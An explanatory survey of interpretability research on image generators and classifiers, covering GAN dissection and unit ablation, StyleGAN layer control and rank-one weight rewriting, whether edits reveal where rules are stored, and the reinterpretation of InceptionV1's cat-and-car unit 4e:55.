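To insert doors into generated pictures, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units in layer 4 of a church generator to fixed high values at one position. Layer 4 has an 8-by-8 grid, so one position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture. Although the inserted values were the same every time, the doors varied in size, orientation, material and style to suit the building around them. The same values usually produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

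The 2020 study repeated this at every position of layer 4 in 10,000 pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or sky. Sometimes the insertion only enlarged an existing door.

So the 20 units contribute something closer to "a door here" than to a description of the door, and the later layers combine this with activations from the surroundings to determine the door's appearance. The generator also reuses the same units across images to draw very different kinds of doors. On the website for *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) contrast composing a scene from objects with replaying a memorised picture, and they claim evidence for "some aspects of composition". The door result supports this modest claim, since a generator that could only replay whole photographs could not fit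 a new door to an existing wall.

It is less clear why no door appears in the sky. The researchers inserted the door units at many positions and measured how much each later layer changed, relative to its usual activity. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In the last layers, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the work by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, says the door can be "vetoed" by later layers if it does not suit the context.

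The word suggests a mechanism that checks the context and blocks unsuitable objects. The measurements fit something simpler equally well. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes

ReLU(door + wall − 1.5)

where "door" and "wall" are signals with values of 0 or 1. On a wall, an inserted door signal gives 0.5. In the sky it gives 0. Nothing has blocked the door, whose signal was just too weak without the wall's. A sum and a threshold would then be enough to produce behaviour that looks like a rule about where doors belong.

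The experiment also does not show that the relevant knowledge lies only in the later layers. When the researchers force 20 units to door values in the sky, the other 492 units at that position keep their sky values. Layer 5 therefore receives a mixture that it probably never received in training, and most of the values are still those for sky. One could test whether this mixture matters by also resetting the sky units, or by copying all 512 activations from a real door position.

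Position may also matter. Convolutional layers usually add a border of zeros around their grids, which provides information about position in the picture. *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020) reports that Progressive GAN relies on this information much more than expected. Sky is usually near the top of a church picture and doors near the bottom, so some of what looks like sensitivity to sky could be sensitivity to height. Comparing walls and trees at the same height would separate the two.

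Bau and colleagues list as open questions why a door cannot go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal. The experiment shows that the effect of door units depends on context, in a way that matches where doors occur in photographs. This is not enough to show that the generator has a fuller concept of a door, which would include, for instance, being able to draw one on a tree house.

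### Units that spoil pictures

Progressive GAN sometimes produces pictures with obvious faults, such as transparent walls or smeared textures. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 and flagged 20 units whose pictures had visible faults, which took about ten minutes. They then set these units to zero in 10,000 pictures that strongly activated them.

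They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes generated pictures and real photographs through a classifier and compares the statistics of its activations. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. Removing the flagged units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random removal. The comparison with random removal is good evidence that the flagged units contribute to the faults. But the pictures were selected for strong activity in those units, so the improvement over all pictures would be smaller.

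Bau and colleagues also tried to find such units automatically. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 pictures that activate it most, and chose the 20 units with the worst scores. Ten of these were among the 20 that people had flagged. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested this method on three Progressive GANs. They also built an alternative. They labelled 2,000 pictures by hand as faulty or normal, trained a classifier on them, and used the classifier's heat maps to estimate where each fault was. They then ranked the generator's units by how much they overlapped with the faulty regions. The table gives the FID for 1,000 faulty pictures of each kind.

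| Treatment of the faulty pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| units that overlap with faults removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| *for comparison: normal pictures* | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The automatic method from *GAN Dissection* improves churches and bedrooms but leaves faces looking worse than removing units at random does. One reason is that a unit can have a bad FID without causing faults. Tousi and colleagues found that the pictures for one unit looked natural even though it had the fifth-worst score in its layer. Pictures that all strongly activate one unit are a skewed sample, and skew worsens the FID just as faults do.

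They also found that several units contribute to each type of fault. Removing the 20 units on either automatic list did not eliminate a certain texture error, because neither list contained all the units involved, but removing 15 hand-picked units did. Removing more units reduces a fault further but also damages the trees and the building. This is what we would expect if the same units also help draw ordinary content, so "artefact unit" may be too narrow a name for many of them.

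Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, propose a different account of what these units do. They examined each unit at each position separately and called an activation rare if it was above zero in at most 30% of 30,000 random pictures. In StyleGAN2, a later GAN trained on faces, setting the rare activations in three early layers to zero reduced the FID of the pictures they repaired from 48.9 to 29.6. Setting random activations in the same layers to zero raised it to 178.0. When they raised the limit for "rare" to 50%, the pictures lost their individual features and kept only basic ones. This suggests that rare activations produce unusual content in general, including faults, and that a repair method based on rarity improves pictures partly by making them more typical.

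### Objects that never appear

Ablation and insertion can only examine objects that the generator draws. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects that are missing altogether. They applied a segmentation network to 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs, and compared the area each kind of object covers. The church generator draws too few people, cars and fences. The bedroom generator leaves out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture.

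They summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance, which has the same form as the FID but compares the areas of named objects:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t contain the average area of each object class in the generated and training pictures, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how those areas vary together. For bedrooms, the distance is 428.4 for an older GAN, WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for its successor, StyleGAN. The distance between two random samples of real bedroom photographs is 5.57, so sampling noise cannot account for Progressive GAN's distance.

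These averages show that people are missing but not what the generator draws instead. The researchers therefore took a real photograph with a person in it and searched for the closest picture the generator could produce. Searching over the 512 random numbers works badly in such a deep network, so they trained a second network to guess the numbers, computed the activations of an intermediate layer from that guess, and adjusted these activations until the later layers reproduced the photograph as closely as possible. Given suitable activations, the later layers can draw anything the whole generator can, so if they cannot draw the person, neither can the whole generator.

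For pictures the generator had made, the search recovered the original with over 99% accuracy. In reconstructions of real photographs, large human figures and the parallel lines of fences vanished. The scene continued in their place, with no distorted or blurred trace of them. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

The search penalised activations that were far from what the early layers would produce, so a failure shows only that the later layers cannot draw the person from activations near the first guess. Some activations further away might work. This gap in the argument hardly matters for what the generator draws in normal use, because normal use does not reach those activations either.

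The generator neglects people but not fountains, even though people are more common in the church photographs, so rarity alone does not explain the omissions. A likely reason is that the discriminator can easily recognise a badly drawn person as fake during training, while a church with an empty forecourt looks like many real photographs. Leaving people out may then be the easier way to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. Bau and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

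### How much could the segmentation network's errors explain?

Nearly all these measurements rely on the segmentation network from the VGG-16 study. The network's outlines agree poorly with human ones even in photographs, and it may do worse on generated pictures because it was trained on photographs. *GAN Dissection* found that it labeled parts of distorted WGAN-GP bedrooms as "sky", "ground" and "building". Ignoring units whose pictures had a high FID removed these false concepts. The problem should be smaller for Progressive GAN because its pictures are more realistic, and human ratings of the labels for the living-room generator suggest this too.

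In the removal tests, errors matter only if the intervention changes how often they occur. If the network finds 70% of all tree pixels both before and after the removal, the measured fall of 53.3% is correct, because both measurements are too low by the same proportion. But if the remaining trees are smaller and harder to recognise, and the network finds only half of their pixels, the true fall is about 35%. Such errors could change the size of the effect considerably, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because trees visibly disappear in the published examples.

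The door experiment is more vulnerable to errors by the segmentation network. That network learned to label doors from photographs in which they are almost always in walls, so it may fail to recognise a door-like shape in the sky. The count of new door pixels would then be too low exactly where the researchers report that doors cannot appear. However, the measurements of change in the later layers do not use the segmentation network, and they also show weaker effects near trees and sky. The examples in the papers show no doors there either. The segmentation network might therefore exaggerate the contrast between walls and sky, but it is unlikely to cause it.

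A similar problem is possible but unlikely in the search for causal units. The search selects units that make the segmentation network detect more trees when the units are on and fewer when they are off, so in principle it could select units that cause false detections without drawing anything a person would call a tree. But it must find one set of units that works across many random pictures, and turning off the units chosen in 2020 by overlap alone also removed trees.

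If the generator drew people too badly for the segmentation network to recognise, the statistics would look the same as if it drew none. But anyone looking at the reconstructions can see that there is no malformed figure in front of the church, only more of the church and the ground.

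## Changing one rule inside a StyleGAN

Progressive GAN receives its random numbers only at its first layer. StyleGAN, which grew out of it, receives them at every layer, so an experimenter can change the input to a few layers and leave the others alone. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe the design. A small network first turns the 512 random numbers into 512 new ones, called w. Each layer then converts w into a style, which consists of a scale s and an offset b for every unit. If x is a unit's activation map, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the layer replaces it with

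s · (x − μ) / σ + b

A StyleGAN starts every picture from the same 4-by-4 grid of activations. Pictures differ only because of their styles and some added noise, which affects details such as the position of individual hairs.

Subtracting μ and dividing by σ cancels the scale and offset that the previous style produced, so each style directly controls only one convolution. But this normalization doesn't change where a unit is more or less active, so an arrangement that forms in an early layer can persist into the final image.

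### What early, middle and late layers change

Karras and colleagues generated faces using one face's styles in some layers and another face's styles in the rest. The layers with grids of 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 determined pose, face shape and glasses. The next layers, up to 32 by 32, affected smaller features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers mainly affected colour and texture.

Training encouraged this independence between layers. For 90% of the training images, the researchers used two different w's, switching from one to the other at a random layer. Mixing two w's in the finished generator then raised the FID from 4.40 to 5.11, compared with a rise from 4.42 to 8.22 in a generator trained without mixing.

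Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, tested which layers control which properties of a room. They trained a StyleGAN on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. For each property, such as indoor lighting, they proceeded as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 pictures and let an existing classifier score each one for the property.
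2. Take the 2,000 highest-scoring and the 2,000 lowest-scoring pictures, and find a flat boundary that separates their inputs to the generator.
3. Generate 1,000 new pictures, move their inputs a fixed distance across the boundary in selected layers only, and measure how much the classifier's score rises.

The third step matters because a boundary alone is correlational evidence. In a bedroom generator, even the least accurate boundary, for "railroad", separated high-scoring from low-scoring pictures with 72.3% accuracy, although bedrooms contain no railroads. The classifier gives every picture some score, and the boundary can separate pictures by any feature that correlates with those scores.

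In a separate study, 20 people per property chose the layers where a change had the most fitting effect.

| Layers | Grid size | Property controlled | People who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 2 | 4 | layout, such as the viewpoint | 95% |
| next 4 | 8 to 16 | objects typical of a kind of room | 90% |
| next 6 | 32 to 128 | attributes, such as lighting | 85% |
| last 2 | 256 | colour scheme | 75% |

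The classifier scores gave the same order, but Yang and colleagues counted every fall in a score as zero. A change that raised the score in half of the pictures and lowered it equally in the other half would therefore still get a positive result. The human choices don't have this problem. The layout result is also limited to indoor scenes, because the layout classifier doesn't work on outdoor ones.

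The experiment shows which layers' styles cause which changes. Changing the middle layers' styles turns a sofa into a bed, but the later layers still have to draw the bed, so the result does not show that the middle layers contain everything needed to draw one.

### Directions or single units?

A change to w usually alters many units at once. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) searched w for useful directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. One of the first directions for faces turned the head but also changed the apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Some attributes still changed together. For example, making a car sportier also gave it a more open road, perhaps because advertisements show sporty cars that way.

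Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, instead changed the style of one unit at a time in StyleGAN2, which has a single style number per unit. They scored, from 0 to 1, how close each number comes to relating to at most one attribute of a face. The style numbers scored 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the numbers in w. Changing gender, grey hair or lipstick through single units also altered other attributes less than using GANSpace's directions did.

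Single units thus gave cleaner control where they worked. The researchers found such a unit for 16 of 26 attributes, but not for others such as "young" or "chubby", which may be mixtures of several visible properties. The comparison does not rule out that a direction within a single layer would work better, because GANSpace's directions come from w, which affects all units in every layer where it is applied.

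### A layer as a memory

Changing a style affects only one picture, so one has to change the generator's weights to affect every picture. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this for one chosen rule, such as "towers end in domes", with little effect on the others.

Bau and colleagues call the list of activations that a layer receives at one position a key, k. The layer's weights, arranged as a matrix W, turn it into a small patch of output, called a value, v:

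v = W k

For a layer with 512 input units, 256 output units and 3 × 3 filters, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304. The layer adds up the overlapping patches from neighbouring positions, so this is an ordinary convolution described in a different way.

The description is useful because similar places in different pictures have similar keys. A key from one tower top also matches tower tops in other churches. A key-value pair therefore works as a rule the generator reuses across images.

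If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a matrix can store each pair exactly:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

As with concepts in superposition, a matrix can store more key-value pairs than it has input units if the keys don't have to be perpendicular, but it may then return some values only approximately.

Now suppose a user wants the key k\* to produce a new value v\*. Let W₀ be the old weights and W₁ the new ones, and let k₁, k₂ and so on be keys from ordinary pictures with their present values v₁, v₂ and so on. Bau and colleagues look for the weights that

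minimise Σ ‖vᵢ − W₁kᵢ‖², subject to W₁k\* = v\*

The second condition stores the new rule, and the first keeps the total error on all the old ones as small as possible. Write C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly the input units are active together. Solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, the standard method for minimising under a condition, gives W₁C = W₀C + Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore:

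```
W₁ = W₀ + Λ dᵀ
d  = C⁻¹ k*
Λ  = (v* − W₀ k*) / (dᵀ k*)
```

The change Λdᵀ is rank-one because every row is a multiple of the same list d. The direction d depends on the chosen key and the usual keys, and the new value affects only Λ.

A made-up layer with two input units shows why C matters. Wall positions have the key (1, 0) and tower tops have (1, 1). The two output numbers are the strengths of "dome" and "tree". The old weights are

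```
W₀ = | 0  1 |
     | 0  0 |
```

so walls give (0, 0) and tower tops give (1, 0), a dome. We want tower tops to give (0, 1), a tree. If the ordinary pictures contain nine wall positions for every tower top, then

```
C = | 10  1 |     d = C⁻¹ (1, 1) = (0, 1)     Λ = (−1, 1)
    |  1  1 |

W₁ = | 0  0 |
     | 0  1 |
```

Tower tops now give (0, 1) and walls still give (0, 0). If we had used the key (1, 1) itself as the direction, tower tops would also have given (0, 1), but walls would have changed to (−½, ½), which is a tree at half strength. Multiplying by C⁻¹ removes the part of the key that tower tops share with walls.

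A perfect result like this is not always possible. Suppose a third kind of position has the key (0, 1) and is nine times rarer than walls. Since (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1), any change to tower tops must be divided between the other two. The formula gives walls one tenth of the change and the rare positions nine tenths, so the method protects common contexts more than rare ones.

A real layer also has non-linear steps after the multiplication, so the formula for Λ no longer holds exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d and find Λ by repeated small corrections. They use several directions when one is too restrictive.

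### From domes to spires and trees

In Bau and colleagues' interface, a user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another and marks similar places in a few more. The new value comes from the pasted object and the direction from the marked places. The researchers replaced church domes with trees by changing the seventh convolutional layer of a StyleGAN2 in a single direction. A second edit, which replaced domes with pointed spires, used ten directions.

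They then generated 10,000 pictures with each edited model and used a segmentation network to measure how many dome pixels had changed to the intended category. To measure unwanted changes, they used LPIPS to compare the areas outside the domes with the same areas in the original pictures. LPIPS is a distance computed from a classifier's activations, and it is zero for identical pictures.

| Weights allowed to change | Dome pixels changed, spires | LPIPS elsewhere, spires | Dome pixels changed, trees | LPIPS elsewhere, trees |
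|---|---|---|---|---|
| one layer, chosen directions only | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| one layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| all layers | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Restricting the direction greatly reduced the unwanted changes and made the edits more effective. A less restricted change to the weights could fit the few examples without carrying over to other pictures.

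The percentages are less exact than they look. For spires, the intended category was "building", so a dome that turned into a blunt block would also count as a success. For trees, the figure may be too low, because the segmentation network may miss trees on towers, just as it might miss doors in the sky. When people compared the spire pictures with unmodified ones, they found the unmodified ones more realistic 63.8% of the time. Nobody rated the realism of the tree pictures, which were meant to look unreal.

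Another experiment compared this method with removing units. Of 1,000 church pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom, copied from stock photographs in the training data. Setting the 30 most relevant units to zero removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Setting 60 units to zero still left four, and other parts of the pictures began to change. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks with few other changes, although its training target was a picture already cleaned by setting 30 units to zero. This suggests that, at least for watermarks, a combination of units can match a concept better than any group of whole units does.

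The same approach works on classifiers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the rank-one update to an image classifier to change how it treats a concept wherever that concept appears.

### Does a successful edit show where a rule is stored?

The dome edit shows that changing the seventh layer is enough to change what the generator puts on towers. It also shows that the keys entering this layer distinguish domes from most other things, since otherwise the rest of the picture would have changed too. It does not establish that the seventh layer stores the rule about domes.

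Suppose one layer turns "tower top" into a "dome" signal and the next turns that signal into a curved outline. Editing either layer could replace domes with trees, so a successful edit to one layer doesn't show that the rule is stored in that layer alone.

An edit can add a rule that the layer did not already store. Bau and colleagues copied a hat onto one horse, and the edited generator then drew hats on horses in many poses. The original generator never did so, and the training pictures contained no horses with hats.

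The researchers chose layers by drawing small patches of activations in isolation and checking how closely the results resembled the same patches in full pictures, rather than by finding where a rule was stored. By this test, layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 were all suitable for editing. In a Progressive GAN that draws kitchens, they reversed the link between bright windows and reflections on tables, so that adding a window made the reflections weaker. They tried a rank-one change at every layer and kept the one at layer 6, which fitted the examples best. This shows where the edit works best, which may differ from where the original link arises.

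Most direct tests of this inference use language models. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) describes ROME, a method that used rank-one edits to change facts in such models. ROME chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which disrupts the model's processing of a sentence, restores the activations in one place at a time and measures how much each restoration helps recover the correct answer. If edits reveal where facts are stored, they should work best in the layers that causal tracing identifies.

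*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not by itself show that the chosen component was necessary or the best one to edit. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), later work with more models confirmed that tracing scores are often poor predictors of editing success. But this varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between tracing scores and editing success of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing would suggest.

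Tracing may also be misleading. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. These are only a few examples, but they mean we can't tell from a mismatch between tracing and editing which one is misleading.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, avoid this problem by comparing edits with other edits. They studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They used probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful from false answers. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads usually had little effect. This initial result suggested that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

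Then Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The selected heads now did about as well as retraining across all layers, but random heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough on their own, and none of those five had scored high with the probes. The earlier difference had arisen because the simple edit was weak. Since Bau and colleagues also optimise their edits, success at one layer of a StyleGAN is similarly weak evidence that the rule is located there.

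An edit may also work in the wrong place because it activates a dormant pathway, one that normally has no effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such an intervention can produce the expected change without acting on the mechanism the model usually relies on. They connect this to rank-one edits of facts and offer it as an explanation for why editing and tracing disagree.

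These findings may not apply to StyleGAN, because language models are built differently and most of these edits concern facts, which are unusually easy to test. For diffusion models, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding DoRI* that different methods pick inconsistent sets of weights as responsible for the same memorised picture. One could test the dome rule by training the best edit at every layer of the church generator, with the same number of directions each time, and comparing the results. If edits at many layers worked equally well, success at the seventh would not show where the rule is stored. Success at only the seventh would be stronger evidence that the rule is stored there, but still not proof, as the hats on horses show.

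## The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1

Researchers edited StyleGAN by changing a layer's weights without first working out what those weights computed. Researchers can also read a trained network's weights to learn how each unit computes its response from the layer before. In the best-known attempt, *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They define a circuit as a group of units and the weights that connect them.

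InceptionV1 has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine blocks, numbered 3a to 5b, in which filters of several sizes run in parallel. Unit 55 of block 4e, written 4e:55, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers used it as a standard example of how a network can pack unrelated concepts into one unit. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread it.

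### Feature visualization and curve detectors

Dissection needs labelled images and can only find concepts on its list. Feature visualization, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed in a 2017 article of that name, needs neither labels nor photographs. It produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit:

1. Start with a picture of random noise and pass it through the network.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation h.
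3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises h, and repeat this hundreds of times.

If x is the picture and η a small step size, each repetition replaces x with

x + η · ∂h/∂x

This rule alone tends to produce an image close to static, which activates the unit strongly but contains nothing a person can recognise. Researchers therefore shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that it builds up only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. They can also make several images at once and favour differences between them, which helps when a unit responds to more than one thing.

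The advantage over photographs is that everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. A unit that responds to grass might be most active on photographs of cows, and the photographs alone would not show which of the two matters. The disadvantage is that the pictures are extreme and look unlike anything in the training data. (Later experiments tested whether people can use them to predict a unit's responses.)

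The circuits researchers especially thoroughly tested several curve detectors in block 3b, units that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues drew artificial curves with many radii and orientations and measured each unit's response in standard deviations of its usual activity. They also rotated images and found that as one unit's response fell, the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. The incoming weights are also consistent with curve detection, since each unit has positive weights from units for short lines along its curve and negative weights from units for lines that cut across it. In later work, the team set such weights by hand and got units that behaved much like the trained ones.

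This is stronger evidence than an overlap score because an artificial curve contains no wheel or plate, so the response cannot depend on the objects that curves usually belong to. The weights also show how the network produces the response.

### A car detector and the dog units after it

The same approach worked for a unit in block 4c that detects cars. It takes input from three units in block 4b that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window unit are positive at the top of the filter and negative at the bottom. The weights from the wheel unit are the reverse, and those from the car-body unit are positive and largest towards the bottom. The car detector is therefore most active when windows are above a car body and wheels are below it. Wheels above a window reduce its activity.

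In the next block, 4d, the car detector's strongest positive weights led to several units that mainly detected dogs, rather than to the more specific car units the researchers expected. InceptionV1 appeared to have a clean car unit and then to mix its signal into these dog units.

Olah and colleagues proposed that this saves units. Suppose two units p and q each detect one kind of dog, and a car activates both. A unit in the following layer can then compute

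ReLU(p + q − 1)

One kind of dog gives p = 1 and q = 0, so the result is 0. A car gives p = 1 and q = 1, so the result is 1. Two units can therefore represent three concepts, and the later unit falsely detects a car only when both kinds of dog appear at the same place. Such errors are rare, which would make cars and dogs a good combination because they are so unrelated. *Zoom In* called this superposition, an idea that Elhage and colleagues later developed.

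### Why 4e:55 counted as evidence

*Zoom In* reported that unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The unit was therefore a clear example of one that mixes unrelated features, and the circuit from cars to dogs offered a reason why a network would form such a unit.

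An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, describes how to check whether the unit detects a property that cats and cars share. If the unit detected "sleekness", then snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, researchers had run experiments like this on similar units and found that they responded only to cats and cars. But such an experiment rules out only the property it tests, so the units might still detect some other shared property.

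A single mixed unit also can't establish superposition, which requires more concepts than units. A network might store two concepts in two units, along directions at an angle to the units' axes, so that each unit carries part of both. The units would be polysemantic even though the network had enough of them, and rotating the axes would give one concept per direction. Researchers nevertheless took the superposition hypothesis very seriously. Olah wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research notes, that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in reverse-engineering networks.

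### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores concepts as combinations of units, researchers have to recover the combinations before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that they train for this purpose. Let x be the list of activations at one position in one layer. The autoencoder works as follows:

1. It computes a strength for each of a large number of sparse features. For feature i this is f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i), where w_i is a list of learned weights and c_i a learned offset.
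2. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d_i, which is a pattern of values over the layer's units, and adds up the results:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

3. Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

‖x − b − Σ f_i(x) d_i‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, so there are many ways to reconstruct the same activations. The penalty favours the ones that use few directions, and λ determines how strongly. (Multiplying by the length ‖d_i‖ prevents training from avoiding the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.)

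The three colours stored in two units show what the penalty does. Equal amounts of red, green and blue add up to (0, 0), so pure green has the same activations as two parts green, one part red and one part blue. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly. With directions of length one, the strengths add up to 1 for pure green and 4 for the mixture, so the penalty pushes training towards the description "green".

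The method therefore assumes that few concepts are present at any one position. It returns a dictionary whether or not the network is built from such concepts. An interpretable direction, like an interpretable unit, is at first only known to correlate with a concept. To show that the network uses the direction, researchers have to intervene on it or find weights in later layers that take it as input.

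### What the sparse features added to the curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the original network. She trained sparse autoencoders on its five earliest layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the number of units they covered. She took activations from ten positions in each image, choosing strongly active positions more often because most positions show background and activate little. Training covered five billion activations.

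To interpret a sparse feature, Gorton used feature visualization and photographs. She divided the range from zero to the feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from each, because looking only at the photographs that activate a feature most can make it seem more consistent than it is.

The known curve detectors leave some orientations uncovered. Gorton tested her sparse features on the same kind of artificial curves that the 2020 study had used. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to the missing orientations. In an earlier layer, one sparse feature responded to brightness gradients. Olah's team had been unable to classify the unit most involved in that feature. The autoencoder divided the unit's activity among brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrasts and more complex striped patterns. Another unit, which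 detected boundaries with fur on one side, contributed to a general boundary feature and a separate one for fur.

These results show that combinations of units carry interpretable information that isn't visible in single units. They are weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses each sparse feature separately. A curve halfway between two detectors' orientations may activate both weakly. Training an autoencoder on curves of every orientation favors a direction in between, because the autoencoder can then represent such a curve with one activation instead of two. Later layers might still use only the two original units.

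The same difficulty affects Gorton's most striking example. The circuits researchers had found a unit in block 3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations, and she suspected it was in superposition. The autoencoder split it mainly into features for a left curve, a right curve and, once again, a double curve. She suspected the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the other two stronger.

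But a larger penalty would favour this outcome even if the network treated the double curve as one feature. Suppose left curves produce the activations (1, 1, 0) and right curves produce (1, 0, 1), so that the first unit is the double-curve unit. A dictionary with one direction for each curve can describe either curve with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. A dictionary with a shared direction (1, 0, 0) and a specific direction for each curve needs two directions to describe either curve, which gives a penalty of 2. Increasing λ therefore pushes the autoencoder to split the unit, regardless of how later layers use it.

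Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without claiming to have tested them systematically. She at first trained on only one branch of blocks 3a and 3b, and later found that features in 3b spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had chosen. The curve results concern early layers, so they do not establish what 4e:55 responds to.

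Researchers have since also applied sparse autoencoders to image generators, but enthusiasm for the method declined. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that by 2024 and 2025 different teams had obtained different dictionaries from the same language model. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, and using them for practical tasks such as detecting lies generally worked no better than simpler methods. In this context, Cammarata proposed going back to the units themselves.

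### A V shape in cats, cars and pool tables

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026. In a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he describes looking again at the images that activate 4e:55 and thinking for a few seconds about what single thing they might have in common. He concluded that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

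The unit also responds to other images that fit this description. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. The IBTimes UK article also reports that rounded shapes lower the activation, which resembles what Hesse and colleagues call encoded absence.

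These examples test the V-shape explanation only if Cammarata predicted them, for instance by guessing that a bullet train would activate the unit and then trying one. If he picked them from images that activate the unit, they are part of the data that suggested the V shape, so they would be expected to fit. Some cases are also open to interpretation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that neither a snail's shell nor a dobermann's face activates the unit. The shell is round, but a dobermann has a long, wedge-shaped head, and someone who knew only the label "V shape" might well have predicted a response. The V-shape explanation also has to cover the furry legs that *Zoom In* reported.

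The essay changed on this point. HeadTopics reports that on 30 October Cammarata clarified that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This claim is easier to reconcile with the feature visualizations, in which whiskers and shiny bodywork must have raised the activation, but it is weaker. If cat details and car details each add to the response beyond what the V contributes, the unit does combine two kinds of object, though the shared V would explain why it combines these two.

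According to the passages in thezvi, Cammarata also found more than a hundred other units in InceptionV1 that each respond to one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. Such units would suggest a simple explanation for the circuit in block 4d, since a unit for "front end pointing left" should have a positive weight from a car detector and also respond to dogs that face left. Cammarata now attributes that circuit to ordinary generalization and composition, and says that nothing in the network uses the combination of dog units to recover the car. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

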